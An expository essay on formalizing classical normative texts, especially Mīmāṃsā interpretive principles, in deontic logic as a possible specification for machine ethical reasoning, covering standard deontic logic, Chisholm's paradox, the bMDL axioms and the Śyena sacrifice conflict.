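# Translating Classical Normative Texts into Formal Logic as a Specification for AI

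## What translating a normative text into logic involves

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. It became a discipline of its own in 1951, when the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright modelled the logic of duty on the logic of necessity. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have since used it to write rules as formulas, from which they can prove further duties. Some have taken their rules from old texts with long traditions of commentary, including the Vedas, the Talmud, the sources of Islamic law and Kant's moral philosophy.

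Part of the recent interest is practical. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes an autonomous system with a separate ethical reasoner, which compares each action the system proposes with explicit formal norms before the system carries it out. Such a reasoner needs a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour precise enough for engineers to build a system to it or check a system against it. Whether a classical text can supply one depends on how translators turn its sentences into logical formulas.

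### From a sentence to a formula

In *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) use a rule from the first book of Plato's *Republic*, that one ought to return what one has borrowed, to show how unstable even a simple norm can be. The rule no longer applies if the person who lent a weapon has since gone mad. Writing the rule as a formula requires several decisions that its wording does not settle.

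The translator needs atomic propositions, the smallest units that the logic treats as true or false. If r stands for "the borrower returns the thing", the rule becomes O(r), where O means "it is obligatory that". But r has no internal structure, so the formula can't specify that the thing returned is the thing borrowed, or that it goes back to the lender and not to a neighbour. A predicate such as Returns(x, y, z), "x returns y to z", can express those links, but the translator must then also say what counts as a loan and what counts as returning it. Logrippo (2009), in *From Sumerian Codes to Computer Code*, calls this a main problem of legal formalization, because readers need such background concepts to understand a law, yet the law often does not contain them. Inheritance law, for instance, relies on a scheme of family relations and of rights that a dead person may have held.

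The translator also has to decide who bears the duty. "One ought" names nobody, and the operator O alone applies to a state of affairs. If a thief takes the sword and abandons it at the lender's door, the sword is back where it ought to be, though the borrower has done nothing. To place the duty on a person, logicians add an agency operator B, read as "Jane brings it about that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) shows why the operator is needed. Jane, a stranger, has a duty not to bring it about that your child is disciplined and a duty not to bring it about that your child is not disciplined, since neither is her business. If p is "your child is disciplined", O alone gives O¬p and O¬¬p, which conflict. Adding B gives O¬Bp and O¬B¬p, and Jane satisfies both by not getting involved.

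The rule also has a condition, since it binds only people who have borrowed something. The translator can write b for "one has borrowed it" and put the condition either inside the operator, O(b → r), or outside it, b → Or. The difference is hard to notice in English, but it affects which conclusions follow in the logic, as the case of the broken promise below shows.

A translator can handle the case of the mad lender by building sanity into the rule's condition, writing a second rule that overrides the first, or keeping a separate list of facts that block the conclusion. Piazza and Sabatini use the third method for a Jewish rule about tefillin, small leather boxes holding passages of scripture. In their version, a person who prays and is male ought to wear tefillin unless it is night. "He prays" and "he is male" are premises of the rule, while "it is nighttime" goes into a set attached to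 it, and the duty follows only if nothing in that set can be derived. A translator can then add exceptions without changing the rule itself.

A more basic worry is that a command such as "Return it!" is neither true nor false, while logic is usually an account of how truth passes from premises to conclusions. The usual solution, according to *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013), is to formalize a description of the norms, such as "according to these rules, the borrower ought to return it", which is true or false. This suits scholars of religious texts, who can set out what a text requires without issuing the command themselves.

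### Standard deontic logic and the two promises

The simplest system for this is standard deontic logic (SDL), which adds the operator O and two axioms governing it to ordinary propositional logic. SDL defines p as forbidden when O¬p holds and as permitted when O¬p does not hold.

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its if-part is obligatory, so is its then-part.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, its negation is not.

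The rule of necessitation makes every theorem of the logic obligatory. Few people defend this as a claim about duty, but it keeps the mathematics simpler. The axioms are usually interpreted using possible worlds. Relative to any given world, the acceptable worlds are those where nobody violates an obligation that holds in the given world. Op is true when p holds in all the acceptable worlds, and axiom D amounts to the assumption that there is always at least one acceptable world.

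The problems start with D, the consistency axiom. Suppose you promise Jones that you will meet him at noon and, under pressure, promise Smith that you will not. Let j stand for "you meet Jones".

1. Oj, from the promise to Jones.
2. O¬j, from the promise to Smith.
3. Oj → ¬O¬j, which is axiom D.
4. ¬O¬j, from lines 1 and 3.
5. O¬j and ¬O¬j, from lines 2 and 4, which is a contradiction.

People do make promises like these, and nobody thinks their situation is logically impossible, only bad. In SDL, however, lines 1 and 2 cannot both be true. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a reasoner that holds both can prove any statement.

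Dropping D does not help much. The formula j → (¬j → q) is a tautology for any q, so necessitation gives O(j → (¬j → q)). Applying K twice, once with Oj and once with O¬j, then yields Oq. Two conflicting promises therefore make any act obligatory, including burning down the town hall. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this deontic explosion, and a logic that allows conflicting obligations has to block it.

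A translator who adopts D therefore assumes that the text contains no conflict of duties. That may be true of a well-drafted tax code, but it is a large assumption to make about a body of scripture before reading it. Broersen and colleagues remark that the name "standard deontic logic" (SDL) is out of date, because nobody in the field still treats it as a standard. Logicians nevertheless use SDL as the baseline for explaining other deontic logics.

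### Conditions, detachment and broken duties

The most common repair ties each duty to its circumstances. The dyadic operator O(A/B) means "A is obligatory given B". An unconditional duty becomes O(A/⊤), where ⊤ is trivially true. On one early reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* traces to Bengt Hansson in 1969, O(A/B) holds when A is true in all the best worlds where B is true. A library might require you to keep quiet, given that you are in the reading room, and to shout, given that you have seen a fire. As dyadic formulas, these rules do not contradict each other, because the consistency axiom now rules out only opposite duties under the same condition.

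Detachment is the step from "A is obligatory given B", together with B, to "A is obligatory". For example, if you ought to return a book given that you have borrowed it, and you have borrowed it, then you ought to return it. It is hard to see what use a conditional duty would be without this step. But if detachment is unlimited, a reader who sees a fire in the library has an unconditional duty both to keep quiet and to shout, which brings back the contradiction that the dyadic operator had removed. The translator still has to say which duties a person may detach, and when.

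The hardest cases are contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only when another obligation has been violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives these examples: if you do not return the library books on time, you must pay a fine; if you have hurt your friend, you should apologize. Legal and religious codes contain many such obligations, including penalties, compensation and penance. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* similarly justifies using deontic logic outside the law on the ground that it covers both the ideal and the actual behaviour of a system.

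Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot express contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another obligation is violated. In the encyclopedia's version of his example, you have promised to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday in any case. Let k be "you keep the promise" and let a be "you apologize".

1. Ok. You ought to keep the promise.
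2. O(k → ¬a). It ought to be that, if you keep it, you do not apologize.
3. ¬k → Oa. If you do not keep it, you ought to apologize.
4. ¬k. You do not keep it.

Lines 1 and 2 give O¬a by axiom K. Lines 3 and 4 give Oa. These contradict each other by axiom D, although the four English sentences could all be true of an ordinary weekend.

Moving a condition into or out of the operator removes the contradiction, but it makes the rewritten line redundant. If we write line 3 as O(¬k → a), it follows from line 1 alone. So would O(¬k → you rob a bank), because in SDL a duty to keep the promise entails a duty to make true any conditional that begins "if you do not keep it". If we instead write line 2 as k → O¬a, it follows from line 4 simply because its if-part is false. In English, neither sentence follows from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these consistent versions "unfaithful".

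Dyadic logic gives lines 2 and 3 the same form, O(¬a/k) and O(a/¬k), and leaves them independent. The old dispute then becomes one about detachment. Logicians call the kind already described factual detachment. Deontic detachment instead infers "A is obligatory" from "B is obligatory" and "A is obligatory given B". Here deontic detachment yields a duty not to apologize and factual detachment a duty to apologize, so no consistent system can allow both without limits. Factual detachment also causes trouble on its own. Suppose that a man is going to kill his mother, and that if he kills her he ought to kill her gently. Factual detachment then gives him a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still leave her alone. Some logicians therefore allow factual detachment only once the violation can no longer be avoided.

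The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones answered with two operators, one for what ought ideally to happen and one for what ought to happen now that things have gone wrong. In their logic, the promise-breaker ideally ought to keep the promise and not apologize, but actually ought to apologize. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which of these duties should guide action, since no one can fulfil both. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, found that one of the conditions defining the system's models conflicts with the rest, and proposed a repair. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI (2026)* still includes the logic among those it offers for checking the reasoning of language models.

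A defeasible rule is one whose conclusion is withdrawn when a stronger or more specific rule applies. If you have agreed to meet someone for lunch and your child begins to choke, the duty to get the child to the hospital overrides the duty to keep the appointment, so you meet an exception to the rule rather than break it. In the logic of defaults, which Piazza and Sabatini build on, such a rule has three parts: if B is proved, conclude D, unless C can be proved false. For Plato's borrower, B is "you borrowed the weapon", C is "the lender is sane" and D is "you return it". If we add the premise that the lender is mad, the duty to return the weapon no longer follows. Defeasible rules need a different logic from the classical one, in which a new premise never removes an old conclusion.

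The two situations look the same from the outside because in both someone had a duty to turn up and did not. *Models of the Chisholm set (2016)* contrasts two explanations, that the duty held only other things being equal or that the person violated it. The person who forgot the lunch perhaps owes an apology, but the person with the choking child does not. A formal system that fails to distinguish the two explanations will assign blame wrongly even where it recommends the right act.

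### The texts and their interpreters

Logicians have mostly chosen traditions whose scholars had thought hard about these problems. The Vedas, the oldest sacred texts of India, contain many commands about sacrifice. Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit philosophical school that flourished from the last centuries BCE until the twentieth century, set out to determine what those commands require. *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic* (Ciabattoni, Freschi and colleagues, 2017) describes the school's general interpretive principles, the nyāyas. Its scholars also used these principles to explain commands that seem to conflict, such as the ban on harming living beings and the Śyena sacrifice, which kills an enemy.

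The Talmud, whose main body took shape by about the sixth century, records rabbis' debates over Jewish law. In much of the argument, the rabbis extend a ruling from one case to another by recognized forms of inference. One of these, kal vachomer, is an inference from a lighter case to a weightier one, or the reverse.

Islamic jurists derive their rulings (fiqh) chiefly from the Qur'an, reports of what the Prophet said and did, the consensus of scholars, and analogy. An analogy depends on finding the legal cause (ʿilla), the feature of the original case that explains its ruling. The jurists also sorted acts into five classes, while SDL has only the obligatory, the forbidden and the optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* points out that the fivefold scheme entails the threefold one, so Islamic thought had the threefold scheme by the eleventh century.

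The European texts are philosophical arguments rather than codes of commands. Immanuel Kant held that one should act only on principles one could will as a law for everyone. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in 1978 that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have rights to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. He called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, and Benzmüller and colleagues use it as their larger case study.

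Logicians like this material because so much of the reasoning is written down, more than in modern law. Logrippo quotes the legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, who wrote that legal writers have rarely discussed their rules of inference and often do not know that they have any. Mīmāṃsā authors discussed their rules and watched for violations. Ciabattoni and colleagues cite Kumārila, one of the school's chief figures, who compared a text whose transmission is reliable at every link except the beginning to "a chain of truthful blind people transmitting information concerning colours". These authors also accepted the principle of non-contradiction and worked to make the Vedic commands consistent. A logician can try to turn a commentator's stated rule of reasoning into an axiom, which leaves less to invent.

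*Understanding Prescriptive Texts*, a joint study by logicians, computer scientists and scholars of Indian and European philosophy, says that Mīmāṃsā texts apply a deontic system "but never explicitly" discuss it. Translating them into logic therefore requires reconstructing the system from their arguments, and the reconstruction can be wrong.

### How to tell whether a translation is good enough

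Faithfulness is the degree to which a formal text preserves the meaning of its source, as distinct from being well formed or consistent. Consistency is much easier to establish than faithfulness, and readers can easily overestimate what it shows. The two repaired versions of the broken promise were consistent but lost the meaning of the original. "One ought to keep what one has borrowed" is as consistent as Plato's rule. Ciabattoni and colleagues require more than that a logic's own theorems contain no contradiction. They also want no contradiction to appear once someone adds the text's commands as premises, a property they call outer consistency. That is a sensible requirement, but commands that the translator has misread can meet it too. And if the source contains a conflict, a formalization without one has changed the source's meaning.

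Machine-checked proof has the same limit. In a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, a computer checks every step from premises to conclusion, so a reader who accepts the premises can rely on the result. But the computer does not check the premises against the Sanskrit or the Hebrew. If the translator has written "keep" for "return", it will verify the consequences of keeping. Benzmüller and colleagues also count faithfulness among their key criteria of success, but they use the word in a different sense. They call an embedding "faithful" when their encoding of a deontic logic inside a more expressive one gives exactly the results of the original logic. This is a relation between two formal systems, so it can hold even when the formulas misstate the source text.

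Judging faithfulness therefore takes other tests, of which three matter most. The test of verdicts checks whether the formal system gives the same answers as the tradition in cases the tradition has decided. The test of reasons checks whether the system preserves the distinctions and grounds behind those answers, such as the difference between a broken duty and an overridden one. The test of new cases, the most important for a machine's specification, checks whether the system gives a usable answer in cases the tradition has not yet decided.

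Plato's rule shows that a formula can pass one of the three tests without passing the others. "Return what you borrowed, unless the lender is mad" passes the test of verdicts, because the madman does not get his sword. It does less well on reasons, because it omits Polemarchus's explanation of the exception in the *Republic*, that friends owe their friends good and never harm. If a sane lender asks for the sword in order to kill his brother, the formula still requires returning it. If the lender is only drunk, someone must decide whether "mad" covers drunkenness before the formula gives an answer. This is a question of open texture, or how far a general word reaches in cases nobody foresaw.

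## Extracting axioms from Mīmāṃsā texts

Mīmāṃsā authors invoked their nyāyas, or interpretive principles, while arguing about particular rituals. They often referred to a principle by a nickname, expected readers to recognize it, and never compiled a list. Around 2015 the logicians Agata Ciabattoni, Francesco Genco and Björn Lellmann, working in Vienna with the Sanskritist Elisa Freschi, began to collect these principles and turn some of them into axioms. Many of the texts had never appeared in translation, and few people could read both Sanskrit and formal logic.

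*Understanding Prescriptive Texts* gives two reasons to think that Mīmāṃsā authors followed general rules rather than solving each puzzle as it came. First, Śabara, who wrote the school's basic commentary in about the fifth century CE, takes each topic through a doubt, a first view, a reply and a conclusion, and the speakers mostly argue over which rule applies. Second, later jurists used the same rules on law books and saw no need to defend doing so. The group adds that Mīmāṃsā authors probably imposed new interpretations on the rituals, which ritual experts did not always accept. Even a perfect logic of Mīmāṃsā would therefore capture only one school's disputed reading of the Vedas.

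### Two principles, from passage to formula

The work has four stages: find a nyāya in use, translate the passage, restate the principle in general terms, and write the formula.

The "half-hen" principle shows how far apart the two ends can be. Kumārila uses it in discussing the Smṛtis, a class of texts whose authority, for Mīmāṃsā, derives from the Vedas. Either they have authority throughout or they have none, *na tv ardhajaratīyatā*, "but not a half-hen situation". The traditional image is of someone who wants to cook half a hen and keep the other half for laying eggs. In general terms, if two purposes exclude each other and one should use a thing for the first, it cannot be that one should also use it for the second at the same time. With □ for "it is necessary that", the formula is:

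□(B → ¬A) → ¬(O(A/C) ∧ O(B/C))

If A and B exclude each other, they are not both obligatory under the same condition C.

The content changes at each stage. Kumārila's verse is about whether to accept a body of texts, while the general version is about what one should do with a thing. The formula omits the thing, replaces the two purposes with two propositions, and replaces "at the same time" with "under the same condition". Each step is reasonable, but another scholar could have drawn a different axiom from the verse, such as one about treating all the statements of a source alike.

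The second principle extends a duty to whatever its performance presupposes. The group found it in the *Tantrarahasya*, a late Mīmāṃsā work by Rāmānujācārya: *yatra tūtpattyādayo na vidhyantarasiddhās tatra svayam eva svasambandhinām utpattyādicatuṣṭayaṃ karoti*. In English, where no other prescription establishes the requirements of a duty, the one available prescription itself creates the further prescriptions that the duty needs. Śabara reasons in a similar way that people must study the Veda before they enquire into duty, because the enquiry will discuss Vedic passages. The general version is that if doing X presupposes doing Y, a duty to do X is also a duty to do Y. As a formula:

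(□(A → B) ∧ O(A/C)) → O(B/C)

This translation loses more than the first. The formula omits the proviso in Rāmānujācārya's rule that no separate prescription covers the requirement. It also replaces "presupposes" with "necessarily implies", which is much wider. People study the Veda for the sake of the enquiry that follows, but "you pour the milk" also necessarily implies "you pour the milk or you burn down the hut". The formula therefore turns a duty to pour the milk into a duty to do one or the other, which nothing in the Sanskrit supports.

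The group cites a third source for this formula, an argument in a later law book that if one ought to execute even a murderer who is a Brahmin (a member of the priestly class), then one ought all the more to execute any other murderer. This argument fits the formula poorly because it extends the same duty from one kind of offender to another, and executing the first does not necessarily imply executing the second.

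### Basic Mīmāṃsā deontic logic

Ciabattoni and colleagues added three axioms to classical logic with a necessity operator, and called the result basic Mīmāṃsā deontic logic (bMDL).

1. (□(A → B) ∧ O(A/C)) → O(B/C). If A cannot hold without B, then a duty to bring about A is also a duty, under the same condition, to bring about B.
2. □(B → ¬A) → ¬(O(A/C) ∧ O(B/C)). Two things that exclude each other are not both obligatory under the same condition.
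3. (□(B ↔ C) ∧ O(A/B)) → O(A/C). If two conditions necessarily go together, a duty that holds under one holds under the other.

The third axiom comes from Śabara's discussion of who may sacrifice. Those who have heard the Vedic injunctions ought to sacrifice, and only the upper three of the four classes can hear them, so the members of those classes ought to sacrifice. Without such an axiom, a duty would depend on how its condition was worded. As van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deontic Paradoxes in Mīmāṃsā Logics*, a ritual that is obligatory for all bachelors is obligatory for all unmarried men, but it does not follow in the logic that it is obligatory for all unmarried blond men. This caution leaves room for exceptions, but it also means that a machine that describes a case in more detail than the rule does will get no answer.

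The axioms do not include a rule of detachment, so accepting both that one ought to perform a certain sacrifice given that one desires heaven and that a particular man desires heaven does not imply that he has an unconditional duty to perform it. This suits scholars studying how the commands relate to one another, but an engineer who wants to know what to do now would have to add such a rule.

The group tested the logic by looking for Mīmāṃsā principles that could be proved in it without being added as axioms. One such principle is that the Veda exists for the sake of action, so anything in it that does not aim at action is not part of its lasting content. Since no action can bring about a contradiction, the group reads this as implying ¬O(⊥/C), where ⊥ is a contradiction. A contradiction implies everything, including its own negation, so substituting ⊥ for both A and B in axiom 2 proves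 the formula. This theorem about duty captures only a small part of the Sanskrit principle.

A weaker test uses Śabara's view that once a text has prescribed something, further prescriptions to the same effect are futile. The group writes this as the equivalence of O(A/C) ∧ O(A/C) with O(A/C). In classical logic any sentence A is equivalent to "A and A", so proving this equivalence is no evidence that the logic fits Mīmāṃsā. The school also held that repetition sometimes matters. Someone who wants several results from an optional sacrifice has to repeat its auxiliary acts, and the group concedes that expressing this would take a different kind of "and".

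### What the proof system delivers

Axioms define a logic compactly, but it is hard to work out what follows from them. Ciabattoni and colleagues therefore built an equivalent sequent calculus, a set of rules for expressions of the form Γ ⇒ Δ, which mean that if every formula in Γ holds, at least one in Δ holds. A standard rule called cut lets a proof use a lemma that does not appear in its conclusion. They showed that every theorem of their logic can be proved without cut. Every formula in a cut-free proof is a component of the formula being proved, so a search for a proof only has to consider those components. The logic is therefore consistent, because a bare contradiction has no components from which to build a proof.

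The search works backwards from the formula in question, finding each rule that could have produced it and trying to prove that rule's premises. Because the rules copy statements of necessity from one step to the next, the search could loop, so the procedure keeps a history of each branch and abandons any step that adds nothing new. Only finitely many combinations of components exist, so the search always stops, in a time that grows at worst exponentially with the length of the formula. The logic is therefore decidable, meaning that a mechanical method can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. If a formula is not a theorem, the failed search yields a finite model in which it is false, which a scholar can inspect to see why.

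These properties are useful in a specification. An engineer can ask whether a duty follows from a set of commands and be sure of getting an answer, though for a long set it could take too long to be practical.

### What the logicians supplied

Some of the formal choices have textual support. The group preferred classical to intuitionistic logic because of a Mīmāṃsā reply, preserved by the philosopher Jayanta, that when two things contradict each other, whoever denies one knows the other to be true. Someone who denies "not A" therefore knows A, an inference that intuitionistic logic does not allow. Scholars who formalized the logic of the Talmud chose intuitionistic logic. Jayanta's passage is weak support on its own, because his example is a shiny object that is either silver or mother-of-pearl, and these are rival identifications rather than a statement and its negation. Van Berkel and colleagues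 report further examples in which Mīmāṃsā authors take the inference for granted.

The dyadic operator also has a source in the texts, though the group had to interpret them to arrive at it. In the Indian Philosophy Blog post *Do Mīmāṃsakas think that one “Ought to sacrifice”* (2015), written while the work was under way, Freschi asks whether Vedic duties are conditional at all. The published logic relies on a metarule that each command identifies the person responsible by that person's desire, so the desire becomes the condition, as in "the one who desires heaven should sacrifice". But the logic represents "desires heaven" as a single propositional letter and does not analyse desire.

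The necessity operator, □, has no textual source. *Understanding Prescriptive Texts* acknowledges that Mīmāṃsā authors did not distinguish necessity from certainty. The group needed the operator to restrict the axioms to connections that are more than accidental. Whether one person harms another is accidental, but harming a man is always harming a living being. They chose the modal logic S4, in which whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary, because it was simple and they had found no principle that required the stronger S5, in which whatever is possible is also necessarily possible. By 2022 van Berkel and colleagues had moved to S5, citing no Sanskrit passage but arguing that necessary statements express facts that people recognize as holding in all possible situations.

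Translators must also decide which facts to put under □. Śabara's argument about eligibility requires it to be necessary that exactly the upper three classes hear the Veda. That was a rule of a particular society, and a modern user of the logic might well refuse to call it necessary.

Mīmāṃsā commands prescribe actions, but the formulas that translate them describe states of affairs. Van Berkel and colleagues state that in their logics for Prabhākara and Kumārila, two leading Mīmāṃsā authors of about the seventh century, the letter for "harm" means that someone has done harm. Its negation means only that this is not the case, so it is true of a man who is asleep as well as one who restrains himself. They defend this simplification by arguing that the logical features of action play no distinctive part in how Prabhākara and Kumārila characterize commands.

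### Later revisions

Van Berkel and colleagues restated the principles behind the axioms for separate logics of individual Mīmāṃsā authors. They extended the first three principles to cover prohibitions, which the later logics represent with a separate operator, and added a fourth.

- P1: If doing one action presupposes doing another that is connected but different, a duty to do the first extends to the second. An action that necessarily involves a prohibited one is itself prohibited.
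- P2: Two actions that exclude each other cannot both be prescribed, or both prohibited, for the same people under the same conditions.
- P3: If two sets of conditions always pick out the same people, a command that holds under one set holds under the other.
- P4: If two fixed duties are compatible, doing both is a duty.

The words "connected but different" in P1 would exclude the duty to pour the milk or burn down the hut, but the axiom omits them and still has □(A → B).

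P4 comes from a remark about a new cloth for a ritual, which is "additional, because it has a different purpose" and so does not replace the old one. Logicians call the step from two duties to a joint duty aggregation. Here it applies only to fixed duties, which hold every day whatever one desires, so their condition is the trivially true ⊤. With ◇ for "it is possible that", the axiom is:

(◇(A ∧ B) ∧ O(A/⊤) ∧ O(B/⊤)) → O(A ∧ B/⊤)

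Van Berkel and colleagues compare the rule to brushing and flossing one's teeth. The two actions are compatible and achieve different intermediate results, so one does both. When two actions achieve the same thing, Mīmāṃsā authors hold that one of them is enough. The axiom keeps the requirement that the actions be compatible but drops the requirement that their purposes differ, although the remark about the cloth mentions only the purposes.

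Adding P4 also changed which sets of commands are consistent in the logic. Suppose a text prescribes three daily rites, and a day has time for any two of them but not all three. In bMDL these commands are consistent, because axiom 2 compares duties only in pairs. With P4, the first two rites combine into one duty, which excludes the third rite, so axiom 2 yields a contradiction.

The new principle also affected the logic of Maṇḍana, an eighth-century author who explained every command as a statement that some action is a means to a result. On this theory, an obligatory action reduces bad karma and a prohibited action adds to it. The first version of the logic had an axiom for a principle Maṇḍana endorsed, that no action is a means to both reducing bad karma and adding to it. While formalizing P4, van Berkel and colleagues saw that this axiom applied to compound actions too. If giving water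 to someone who needs it is obligatory and shooting someone is prohibited, the axiom makes it impossible to shoot someone with the right hand while giving water with the left, which people can obviously do.

They withdrew the axiom and moved the restriction into the definitions. An action now counts as obligatory if it is a means to reducing bad karma and not also a means to increasing it, and the definition of a prohibited action mirrors this. Oddly, this makes shooting while giving water neither obligatory nor prohibited, because the combined act is a means to both results. Shooting remains prohibited, but a machine that checked only the combined act would find no rule against it.

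P1 also fails in Maṇḍana's logic, but in this case the failure matches his own view. For Maṇḍana, a "means" is sufficient to produce a result, whereas a necessary preparation may produce nothing by itself. He explained separately why a rational person would not skip such a preparation.

The most recent revision reached axiom 1. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025), in *Mīmāṃsā on ‘better-not’ Permissions*, use a newly extracted principle that commands concern only what people can do and can also refrain from doing. Śabara argued, for instance, that a sentence against kindling fire in the sky cannot be a real prohibition, because nobody can kindle fire there. The principle is plausible, but with the original axiom 1 it makes every duty contradictory:

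1. O(A/C), which is any duty at all.
2. □(A → ⊤), because ⊤ is always true.
3. O(⊤/C), from lines 1 and 2 by axiom 1.
4. ¬□⊤, from line 3, because whatever is obligatory must be avoidable.
5. □⊤, because ⊤ is a theorem. This contradicts line 4.

The repair adds ¬□B to the if-part of axiom 1, so that a duty no longer extends to what is bound to happen. The duty to pour the milk or burn down the hut remains, because that outcome is avoidable. The same paper notes that each Mīmāṃsā command has only one action, and that compound formulas belong to a later stage of reasoning, when one considers everything together. The logic does not distinguish a command in the text from a duty derived from it.

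The group rightly revised its logic as it read more texts, as anyone reconstructing a logic from evidence should. It withdrew one axiom after discovering P4 and rewrote another after discovering that commands must be avoidable. But an engineer who had built a system on the 2015 axioms would already have had to revise it, and further changes are likely because much of the literature is still untranslated.

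*Normative reasoning in Mīmāṃsā* (Gulisano, 2021) describes the method as trial and error. The group checked each draft of the logic for contradictions, and if they found one, they reanalysed the principles and wrote different formulas. Because this method selects for consistent logics, the consistency of the result is weak evidence that it matches the texts.

### The nyāyas outside the logic

The group sorts the nyāyas into three kinds, a division that the Mīmāṃsā texts do not make. Readers use hermeneutic principles to work out where a command begins and ends and which parts of its wording count. Linguistic principles concern how Sanskrit works, for example that Vedic words have their ordinary meanings. Deontic principles concern how duties relate to one another, and the axioms come only from these. Of about 200 nyāyas Ciabattoni and colleagues had considered by 2015, only 50 were deontic.

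Mīmāṃsā authors interpreted singular nouns differently in two commands, one to wipe "the goblet" and the other to kill "a piece of cattle". They held that the number does not count in the first command, because the reader already knows of the goblets, so the sacrificer should wipe however many there are. In the second, the animal is part of what is newly prescribed, so the sacrificer should kill exactly one. *Understanding Prescriptive Texts* acknowledges that such distinctions "disappear" in logical terms. A translator must apply the hermeneutic principle before writing a formula that covers all the goblets, and the formula does not record why it covers them all.

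These principles can even supply part of the formula. If a text prescribes a sacrifice and mentions no result, Mīmāṃsā authors postulate happiness as the result. The condition C in O(A/C) is usually a desire for the result, so in this case a hermeneutic rule supplies C. A machine given only the formulas and axioms would therefore need people to interpret every new text for it, and interpretation was most of what Mīmāṃsā authors did.

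Many deontic principles do not fit the logic either. One says that the agent of a duty must be the person the prescription identifies, which requires variables for people. Others govern the order of work, such as whether to sprinkle the rice, barley and millet before threshing any of them or to finish with the rice first, and these require a representation of time. Another says that the Veda prevails where a Smṛti text would make a Vedic passage meaningless, but the logic has no ranking of authorities. The axioms also do not include rules for suspending one of two conflicting commands, such as preferring the more specific one.

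### Other ways to formalize the school

Gulisano describes the group's aim as "extracting" a logic from the texts instead of "imposing" one on them. The contrast is real but only partial. Van Berkel and colleagues report that bMDL without its necessity operator is identical to the dyadic version of a deontic logic already in the literature. This may mean that the Mīmāṃsā authors had found principles that logicians later found independently, or equally that people trained in modal logic tend to abstract texts into forms they know.

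In a 2021 study, Eberhard Guhe used an existing logic of action to formalize how Gaṅgeśa, a philosopher of the separate Nyāya school, dealt with the Śyena sacrifice. An existing logic has known properties and allows direct comparison with other theories written in it, but its axioms come from its designers. Van Berkel and colleagues considered the same logic for Maṇḍana because it also distinguishes actions from results. They decided that it was more complex than they needed, might impose conditions that Maṇḍana did not hold, and lacked a symbol for a bad outcome. An extracted logic can also impose unwanted conditions, as the withdrawn axiom shows, but a researcher can at least trace them to a passage and check whether it supports them.

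A third approach starts with the school's concepts. In *Duty and Sacrifice*, Freschi, Ollett and Pascucci (2019) reconstruct the theory's framework, including its distinction between strong and weak duties and its classification of ritual actions, before formalizing its core. *Deontic Concepts and Their Clash in Mīmāṃsā* (2021) likewise bases its formalism on the distinctions that Mīmāṃsā authors drew. Starting with the concepts makes it harder to lose a distinction that no single inference depends on. The extracted logic, by contrast, began with one operator for all obligations, and the group added a weaker one for optional sacrifices only in its later work on Kumārila.

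## Conflicting commands: the Śyena sacrifice

One Vedic command reads "One should not harm any living being". Another tells anyone who desires to kill an enemy to perform the Śyena sacrifice, a one-day ritual that is supposed to cause the enemy's death. The sacrificer offers a drink called soma. Van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues point out in *The Gentle Murder Paradox in Sanskrit Philosophy* that, unlike an animal sacrifice, the ritual itself involves no violence, and only its result is violent. Mīmāṃsā authors could not dismiss either command as a mistake, because they held that the Vedas have no author, human or divine, and contain no contradictions.

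Prabhākara, Kumārila and Maṇḍana agreed that nobody should perform the Śyena, but for different reasons. They disagreed about what sort of command prescribes it, so the logicians used a different operator for the command in formalizing each thinker's view.

### Four formulas and eight states

Let s stand for "you perform the Śyena", k for "your enemy dies", h for "you harm someone" and d for "you desire to kill your enemy". F(A/B) means "A is forbidden given B". On Prabhākara's reading, the case comes to four formulas:

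1. F(h/⊤). Harming is forbidden, whatever the circumstances.
2. O(s/d). If you desire to kill your enemy, you ought to perform the Śyena.
3. □(s → k). Performing the Śyena always kills the enemy.
4. □(k → h). Killing the enemy always harms someone.

In standard deontic logic (SDL), a person with the desire would have a duty to perform the Śyena, and hence to do the harm it involves, which contradicts their duty to do no harm.

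The dyadic logic avoids the contradiction. A prohibition extends to any act that involves the forbidden one, so lines 1, 3 and 4 give F(s/⊤), which means the Śyena is forbidden whatever the circumstances. Line 2 makes it obligatory given d, the desire to kill. The axioms rule out an act that is both forbidden and obligatory under the same condition, but ⊤ and d are different conditions as long as someone could lack that desire. If everybody necessarily had it, the duty would become O(s/⊤) and the set would be contradictory.

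In 2015, Ciabattoni and colleagues, who still wrote the ban as a duty not to harm, proved that the four formulas are consistent by searching exhaustively for a proof of a contradiction and finding none. They also built a model that makes the result easier to see. Lines 3 and 4 allow four courses of events, and each can happen with or without the desire, so the model has eight states.

| What happens | Without the desire to kill | With the desire to kill |
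|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes to harm | State 1: no command broken | State 5: Śyena command broken |
| You harm someone, but your enemy lives | State 2: ban broken | State 6: ban and Śyena command broken |
| Your enemy dies without the Śyena | State 3: ban broken | State 7: ban and Śyena command broken |
| You perform the Śyena and your enemy dies | State 4: ban broken | State 8: ban broken |

All four formulas hold in this model. In state 1, which Ciabattoni and colleagues call a "Vedic state", a person breaks no command. Someone who never desires to kill can obey both commands.

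### What each author tells the would-be killer

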